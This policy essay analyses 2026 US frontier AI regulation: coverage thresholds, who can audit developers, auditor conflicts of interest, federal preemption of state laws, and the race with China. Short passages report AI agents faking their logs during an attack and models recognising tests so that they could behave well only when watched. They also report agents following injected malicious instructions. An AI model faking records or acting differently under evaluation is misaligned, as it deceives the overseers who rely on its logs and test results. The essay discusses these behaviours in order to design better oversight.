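Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. Some of the dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI companies to banks, which can become dangerous overnight because of how they operate, rather than to drugs, which do not usually change after they leave the factory. Under their approach, officials would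 not have to decide whether an update was large enough to count as a new model, and the company could report on all its work at regular intervals.

Existing laws do this only in part. SB 53 and the June House draft reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Utah's bill had nearly the same test. But these tests apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and the safety plans in SB 53 and the July bill cover only frontier models. OpenAI would have to publish a safety plan, but a small model it distilled from a large one could fall outside that plan.

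Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a laboratory can build. Suppose a company raises $5 billion from investors, spends it all on a frontier model and has no sales. It would avoid SB 53's heavier duties. The July bill relies more on spending, but its large tier requires both $1 billion in AI spending and revenue above $50 million over three years. The company would therefore avoid that tier too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion in a single year.

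A company might try to avoid a size test by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. SB 53 and the July bill deal with this by combining the figures for companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

They worry more that dangerous abilities might spread to developers well behind the leaders. A rule based on size would then miss many of the people who could cause harm. They admit they have no very good answer, but they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

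### Measuring what a model can do

A capability test can cover a dangerous model regardless of what it cost or who built it. Under the White House order of June 2026, a model's score on the classified hacking benchmark determines its status, so a model that five people trained with 10^24 operations could qualify.

However, the developer cannot easily predict this. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and seems to leave the definition to the classified process. A developer can calculate 6ND before buying any computing time, but it cannot know in advance how a model that does not exist yet will score on a secret test.

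The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts will usually fail if allowed one attempt and usually succeed at least once if allowed 50. A law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts and the tools available to the model, or let an agency do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous result brings new legal duties, companies have a reason not to look for one.

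The EU combines the two methods. It sets a threshold of 10^25 operations and also lets the European Commission designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities. The July bill includes no such power. Adding one would be a better way to cover efficient small models than lowering the compute threshold, which would also cover many harmless ones.

### Five models under each rule

The table illustrates the differences with hypothetical examples, in which the first company has $20 billion in annual revenue and the small firm has $10 million.

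| Developer and model | Compute above 10^26 | SB 53's $500 million test | July bill's large tier | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company, main model of 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if it scores high enough |
| Same company, distilled model of 5 × 10^24 | Missed | Company covered, but its plan need not include this model | Company covered, but its plan need not include this model | Covered if it scores high enough |
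| Laboratory with $5 billion in spending and no sales, model of 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered if it scores high enough |
| Small firm, efficient model of 3 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered if someone tests it and it scores high enough |
| Foreign developer, open-weight model of 3 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Officials can test it but cannot recall it |

Small firms are the best argument for a capability test, but the test only helps if someone applies it to their models. Under the voluntary June order, a firm that nobody in government has heard of can release its model without asking for a review. A mandatory rule would still depend on the firm testing its own model or on officials learning that the model exists.

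A foreign open-weight model is easier to test, since officials can download it. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025. The July bill covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so it might apply to a Chinese company whose model exceeded 10^26 operations in training and was popular with Americans. But the government would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

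SB 53 would probably not cover an American startup that modified such a model either. The law counts the original training toward the model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough to reach the law's threshold, and the startup might have used only a tiny fraction of that. Lawmakers could instead restrict who may possess or use the most dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

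## Who is able to check a frontier developer

A capability test catches a dangerous model only if someone competent runs it and people outside the company hear the result. The audits in the FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord also depend on finding a suitable outside auditor. The five main candidates are CAISI, the NSA, private auditors licensed by government, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a regulator that the industry sets up for itself. A good checker needs access to the models, the skill to test them, independence from the developer and some power to act on the results, and none of the five has all of these yet.

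### CAISI and the NSA

CAISI is the obvious choice, since testing frontier models is its job, but its budget is small and its leadership unstable. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. If an experienced tester costs $400,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, that budget would pay for 25 testers and leave nothing for computing power. The June House draft would have given CAISI ten times as much. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since.

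CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under voluntary arrangements, Broadband Breakfast noted in June. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports, and members of Congress were asking why.

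CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring CAISI more money and attention. Both could happen, but staff who report to a White House that has promised not to slow AI down will probably find it harder to publish results that support doing so.

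Congress could give CAISI a more secure legal basis by establishing it in statute. A House committee approved a bill to do so in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The NSA has far more money and some of the best hackers in government. Under the June order it can examine a model for up to 30 days, but only if the developer volunteers, and it looks only at hacking. It has an unusual conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it may want to keep secret some of the flaws a model finds. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw, and in 2017 other attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

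The NSA's secrecy is easier to fix. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that export rules have long listed public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while officials kept their own methods classified. The government could publish the level of ability that triggers a review without publishing the test.

### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

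Licensed auditors do not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office check every year whether there are enough of them and whether they are independent, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. The newsletter warns that if only three firms qualify, waiting for one could delay a developer as much as a ban would. But the bill's deadline depends on a licensed organization having room, so a shortage would more likely delay the audits than the models. Representative Josh Gottheimer doesn't think outside audits are enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

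For now, most of the expertise needed to check a frontier developer, outside government and the companies themselves, belongs to a few small groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR and Redwood Research were able to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from the agents' own messages, but they did so after the attack, using records that OpenAI let them see.

Embedding evaluators in a company is meant to involve them earlier. An evaluator with access like an employee's can read internal messages about a training run, watch how staff handle a warning, and ask why a test disappeared from a report. But the company can still limit or end that access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the reason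 was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to.

### A regulator run by the industry

Brokers in the United States must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its member firms and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign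 Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month that the White House was already considering something similar. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*), reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, former NSA official Vinh Nguyen expected Jay Clayton, who oversaw FINRA as SEC chairman, to let the Accord's signatories go ahead.

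If taking part became a condition of release, the body would effectively be granting licenses, which the administration says it opposes. A government agency would also have to supervise it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker under its fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body cannot exercise that much government power without supervision.

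An AI body's small membership is another problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on the market, but an AI body that began with the Accord's six signatories would find it very hard to expel OpenAI. Its members would also be voting on their own rules. Nguyen would therefore add members from banks and hospitals that use the models, and from public-interest groups, who could take a rejected proposal to a government overseer. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulators only a narrow role alongside public oversight.

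| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | If the developer agrees | Experienced testers, very little money | Developers don't pay it, but the White House is close | None of its own, though Commerce can use export controls |
| NSA | Up to 30 days, if the developer volunteers | Excellent on hacking | Developers don't pay it, but it has its own uses for software flaws | Decides which models are covered but cannot block them |
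| Licensed auditors | Set by law | Few organizations could do the work today | Weak if the developer picks and pays | Can criticize a company, cannot order repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the best, on the company's terms | Strong but scarce | The company can end the arrangement | Whatever they may publish |
| Industry body | A condition of membership | Could afford industry salaries | Weak unless outsiders control the board | Strong only if membership is compulsory |

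### Who picks and pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the client for five years. If a harsh report gets the auditor replaced, the auditor loses $10 million. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of leading to $50 million in fines and lost business, its expected cost to the auditor is $2.5 million. Many auditors would write the harsh report anyway, but the developer can look for one who won't.

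The FRONTIER Act bans auditors from having a financial interest in the client or being paid according to the result, but they still have an incentive to please the developer so that it hires them again. Lori Trahan's revision would have the government assign the auditor, who could then write a harsh report without losing the next job. The developer could still put pressure on an assigned auditor if the bill's text lets it delay the fee or reject the assignment.

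California's 2026 auditor registry is a lighter remedy. It makes it easier to identify auditors and trace complaints about them, but a developer can still choose the most lenient one registered. Utah may go further. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia and his colleagues there are considering mandatory audits and ways to prevent such conflicts of interest.

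Evaluators could also be paid from a common pool. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund them. The Council on Foreign Relations article would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund whoever defines "safe". Putting the standard first seems right to me, since a biased standard would affect every audit and a biased auditor only some of them.

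### What went wrong in finance

People who want AI audits often compare them to financial ones, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI models* does. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work, so an honest audit put both fees at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit and made a committee of the board responsible for hiring them, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Inspectors from the body that Congress set up at the same time found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower, but these deficiencies remain after two decades of reform in a field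 with agreed accounting rules.

Credit rating agencies did worse. Companies that sold mortgage bonds paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, much as Trahan's plan would assign auditors, but negotiators reduced the proposal to a study and the SEC never adopted assignment. Congress did create an office to supervise the agencies and removed many legal requirements to rely on their ratings. Opponents of assignment argued that a rater with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. That is a fair worry about AI auditors too, and a reason to base assignments partly on past performance.

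In 1994, finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never used half of the available price steps for many big stocks, which kept the dealers' profit on each trade high. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the predecessor of FINRA, which regulates brokers, had failed to police the dealers who dominated it. The predecessor separated its regulatory staff from the market it ran and put more outsiders on its boards. Today FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry. But the professors had found the problem in published prices, and AI has nothing comparable, so CAISI's decision to stop publishing seems more harmful than it might look.

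### What tests can miss

An independent auditor would still need to know what to measure and against which standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, has raised both questions, Keith reported. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the Accord doesn't specify either.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR wrote that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, after Claude Mythos Preview came out at "at least 16 hours". The trouble is a shortage of long tasks. If a model passes three out of five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Long tasks are slow and expensive to build, and models are improving faster than evaluators' methods, a problem that Krywko discusses in *Can independent AI auditors keep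 up with frontier AI development?*

Models can also recognize a test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, and a good score would then mean little. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or, with enough access, look inside the model for signs that it has noticed the test. That access is one reason embedded evaluators could learn more than a visiting auditor.

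An agent can also reach the right result in a harmful way. Sayash Kapoor told AP that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the correct flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Checking every step requires accurate logs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked theirs. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for records made at the time, so oversight begins too late.

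Even if a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 realistic tests, its true rate of dangerous behavior could be as high as about 0.3%, which is far too high for a widely used model.

Testing can be dangerous too. The three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July came from misconfigured outside evaluations. A law requiring more testing by more organizations would create more chances for this mistake, so an auditor's license should probably depend on its ability to contain a model as well as test one.

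### How to tell whether audits work

The most useful evidence I know of comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

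This supports Trahan's approach, with two cautions. First, the researchers changed several things at once, so the effect of assignment alone is unknown. Second, another inspector can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe.

Officials could still run similar checks on AI audits. They could arrange for a developer to leave a known, harmless gap in its monitoring and see whether the auditor finds it. They could also have two auditors inspect the same company separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because auditors trained in the same methods tend to miss the same things.

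Finding faults matters only if someone fixes them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A public list of the changes auditors asked each company to make, with dates for the repairs and any delayed releases, would be good evidence of whether audits change behavior.

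## Whether federal law should replace state law

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed rules for frontier developers, while Congress is still debating its own. Most federal proposals would stop states from enforcing such rules, and the dispute over this has probably delayed federal safety legislation more than any disagreement about audits or incident reports. Companies accept federal duties more readily if those duties replace state ones. Many state officials and safety groups would rather have no federal law than lose the state laws, so a bill that satisfies one side tends to lose votes it needs from the other.

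### Ceilings and floors

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Preemption is express when Congress includes a clause in the statute that overrides state law. Without such a clause, a court can still find conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

An express preemption clause can set a ceiling that states may not exceed. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food bill that would displace any state requirement "not identical to" the federal one, including stricter limits on long-lasting chemicals in packaging. A clause can also set a floor, which lets states require more. For example, covered employers must pay at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and about thirty states have set a higher one.

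### From the moratorium to Colorado

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Opponents included consumer advocates, state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senators tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but the deal collapsed, and on 1 July they voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the moratorium was clearly going to fail.

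Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress that month (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026), and the leaders gave up in early December.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money left over from their share of a $42 billion federal broadband program after they pay for building networks.

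The order does not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a judge. One of its suggested arguments is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument looks hard to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The broadband condition has a different weakness, which is that Congress did not mention AI laws when it created the program in 2021.

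The White House can also discourage a state law before it passes. On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, and considered it "unfixable." Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back in the coming session. With only this letter, the administration may have achieved its clearest success against a state safety bill.

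On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the framework light on protection. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement based on conflict preemption. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

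Trump's December order asked the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices might override state laws that make AI alter truthful answers. Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring model's scores to avoid disadvantaging older applicants. The FTC might call the adjusted scores deceptive, but the developer could answer that it had told employers about the adjustment.

A policy statement also doesn't bind judges. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim that its approval of drug labels overrode stricter state rules. It let Diana Levine, a musician who lost an arm after an injection, keep the damages she had won under state law.

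Colorado changed its law before a court ruled on suits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it. In late November Broadband Breakfast still listed a ruling on the task force's cases or the FTC's theory as something to watch for.

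### What the federal clauses would displace

The 2025 moratorium would have covered laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The narrower House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would still have let them regulate how people used one.

That distinction is hard to apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a law about how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but one that requires a company to retrain a model before release might not. It also concludes that the draft would have affected the three states' frontier laws most. The draft would probably have overridden those laws, because it barred states from keeping such laws "in effect" as well as from passing new ones, although the Washington Examiner reported that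 it would not override them.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling," according to Roll Call (2026).

Section 9(b) of the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower still, which helped win over some of the draft's critics. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still pass laws on child safety and on the people and companies that use AI. Whistleblower protections fall outside all three areas, so California's would probably remain in force.

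The July clause has no expiry date, and the word "new" is unclear. It could mean state laws passed after the federal one, which would spare California's, or duties that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intend to cover existing laws, because Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three states' laws as targets in its summary. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue over violations of the federal rules, unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violations.

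The ban on state rules also covers more companies than the federal duties. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an "artificial intelligence developer" is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal duties start at 10^26 training operations. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would not have to report a break-in to the federal government, and it could argue that no state may require a report either. The sponsors might reply that the heading of the clause banning state rules mentions only "frontier AI," but they could settle the matter by adding the threshold to the clause.

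Trahan's November revision would replace this ceiling with a floor, leaving more protective state laws in place, though she has not released the text. The Senate draft is also unpublished, but Stan reported in September that it would override state AI laws.

### The Illinois audit under each proposal

Illinois's SB 315 would require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits. Two hypothetical companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The leading company has $20 billion in annual revenue and has spent $30 billion on AI over three years, while the smaller one has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $900 million over the same period.

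| Federal law | Leading company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| None | Illinois audit every year | Illinois audit every year |
| June draft | Federal audit every six months, with the Illinois duty suspended for three years | Same as the leading company |
| July bill | Federal audit every year and a second check at least every six months, with no Illinois audit | No required audit |
| Trahan's revision | Federal audits, plus the Illinois audit if it counts as more protective | Probably the Illinois audit, if the federal size tests stay the same |
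| Senate draft | Illinois audit probably displaced, with government testing possible | Same, if the bill covers its models |

Under the July bill, neither the federal government nor Illinois would require the smaller company to be audited, because it has spent less than the $1 billion that triggers a federal audit and Section 9(b) stops Illinois from requiring one. For the leading company, the gap would be temporary. Section 9(b) has no separate starting date, so the Illinois duty would end when the bill became law, but the first federal audit might not start for another year. Congress could fix both gaps by letting each state duty continue until a federal one applied to the same company.

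A floor avoids these gaps but requires a way to compare two laws. Suppose the federal law lets government choose the auditor, while Illinois lets the company choose but requires audits of more companies. Illinois's law would be weaker on auditor selection but stricter on coverage. A judge could compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and might reach a different answer each way. Trahan's text would need to specify the method, or companies could spend years in court finding out which audits the law required.

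### One national market

Industry's best argument for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state. If California requires a change in how a developer tests its model, people in Ohio get that change too, though they had no vote on it. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and no state has an agency like the NSA to test a model's hacking skills. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle these risks.

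Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a consistent standard across all 50 states. He told a panel on 1 December that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while other rules restrict the information they need to do so. He also warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult, Keith reported.

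Complying with separate state laws can be a significant cost for the small firms those laws cover. If 20 states each pass an AI law that costs a company $50,000 to follow, the total is $1 million. That is 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million a year, and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion.

But this is a weak argument for Section 9(b), because the state frontier laws mostly exempt small companies. Nor would the clause solve Schruers's age-verification example, since it expressly lets states keep their rules on age checks. Large developers can usually follow the strictest frontier law everywhere. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, provided it sends the report to both states. The burden would grow if states began to require different tests or incompatible safety plans, and companies have good reason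 to want a national rule before that happens.

### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Most of the estimated saving therefore rests on a forecast of economic growth, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

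Federal taxes take roughly 17% of economic output, so the extra revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1% of the country's likely output over the decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to annual output by the end of ten years, and perhaps half that on average over the period. If he is right, CCIA's figure implies that repealing state AI laws would add more to output than AI itself. His forecast is among the lowest, and AI has improved a lot since, so CCIA's figure isn't impossible, but it would be true only if state laws held back a very large share of AI's gains.

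The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. Companies have to follow only the bills that pass, so the patchwork is much less severe than the first number suggests. CCIA's estimate also concerns preemption of state AI laws generally, so it is of little use in judging the July bill, which would leave most of those laws in place.

### The states' case

States have acted while Congress has not. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." A three-year freeze on state AI laws enacted in June 2023, just after Sam Altman first asked senators to require licenses, would have expired in June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed the Treasury.

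States can also try ideas that Congress later adopts. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill, Illinois's legislators passed one, and the June House draft expanded it into federal audits twice a year, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. Virginia decided to study licensed auditors before creating any. A state can also correct its own mistakes, as Colorado's legislators believed they were doing in May, while a mistake in a federal ceiling would affect every state until Congress fixed it.

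On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws. The signers were fewer than 3% of the country's state legislators, but their opposition crosses party lines. Fiefia signed the letter and then, despite having resisted the White House on AI, beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

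The case for state power is strongest while federal rules are missing or weak. Butler has opposed every federal preemption effort since December 2025, but he accepts that a strong national law could provide a common standard. He wants Congress to match the best state protections and leave judges to resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would then have less reason to complain about inconsistent rules, and states would keep their existing protections.

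### What the new majority changes

The incoming Democratic majorities can keep a broad moratorium from reaching a vote. They can also put Trahan's floor in the main House bill, with or without Obernolte's support. But Senate Republicans can still filibuster the bill, and including a floor may lose Republican votes because companies would still face most of the state rules they want to escape.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and Democrats lack the votes to override him on their own. He has not said whether he would veto a federal floor, but it would be hard to reconcile with the "minimally burdensome" standard he asked for in March. His litigation task force and the FTC can continue their work without new legislation, although Congress could try to cut off their funding.

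If Congress blocks a federal law that would bar stricter state rules, and Trump blocks one that would only set a minimum standard, the state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. The Justice Department may therefore face more state AI laws and more officials willing to defend them. Companies would then have a stronger reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for one national rule.

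## Whether restraint would hand the lead to China

Almost every proposal for AI safety rules draws the objection that it would benefit China. The objection rests on four premises: China is close behind, safety rules would slow American companies significantly, China would not slow down too, and losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules reduce. If any of these is false for a particular rule, the objection to that rule fails.

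### How close China is

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese and most of the closed ones are American, so people often treat this as the gap between the countries. When Epoch compared the countries directly in January, it found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but it measured only hacking tasks.

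CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models measured the gap between American and Chinese AI by tasks solved rather than in months. The best American model it tested solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Developers in both countries have since released much stronger models.

Stanford's AI Index, cited in Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), shows a smaller gap. On a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's best model had 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. The percentage means very little because the zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink it to 1.6% without changing any votes. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is close, but votes on chatbot answers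 may not show which model is better at a week of difficult programming.

All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. In April, Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos Preview to the public, so a comparison of public models would have understated the American lead. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. The figures also leave out how many chips each country has to run its models on, and China is much weaker on that measure.

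If China is four months behind, its best model matches what the best American model could do four months ago, but Chinese developers might need more than four months to reach today's American level, particularly if they are short of chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The first premise therefore seems mostly right about models, though nobody outside the companies can say whether the lead is closer to four months or a year.

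### Stolen weights and copied answers

A lead also disappears if a rival steals the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants America to win the race, complained in 2024 that the laboratories were handing their secrets to the Chinese government "on a silver platter". A RAND report that year identified 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. It defined five levels of security and concluded that nobody could yet reach the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments.

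A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit connection in under five hours. If the machines holding the weights could send only one megabit a second, the theft would take about six months, while customers could still receive around 125,000 characters of text per second in total. Anthropic announced limits of this general kind in May 2025, though they don't do much to stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

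In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. The files described how to build the systems but did not include a finished model. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished model but not necessarily the knowledge to build the next one, so the United States could regain its lead unless there were another theft.

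Distillation uses only a model's answers, so it doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, Huxiu reported.

Anyone who takes the race seriously therefore has a reason to support safety rules that protect model weights from theft. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights. If better security would delay a company by six weeks and a theft would erase a six-month lead, then, counting only time, the security is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 25 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the company could improve its security without stopping other work.

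### How much time the rules would cost

The second premise is usually asserted without evidence, and whether it is true depends on the rule. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months the FRONTIER Act, the state laws or the White House's 30-day review would delay a developer.

Incident reports and audits take staff time and money, but a company can keep training models while the auditors work. The few people who secure the models may also be the ones who answer the auditors' questions, and the time this takes from security work could matter more than the fees.

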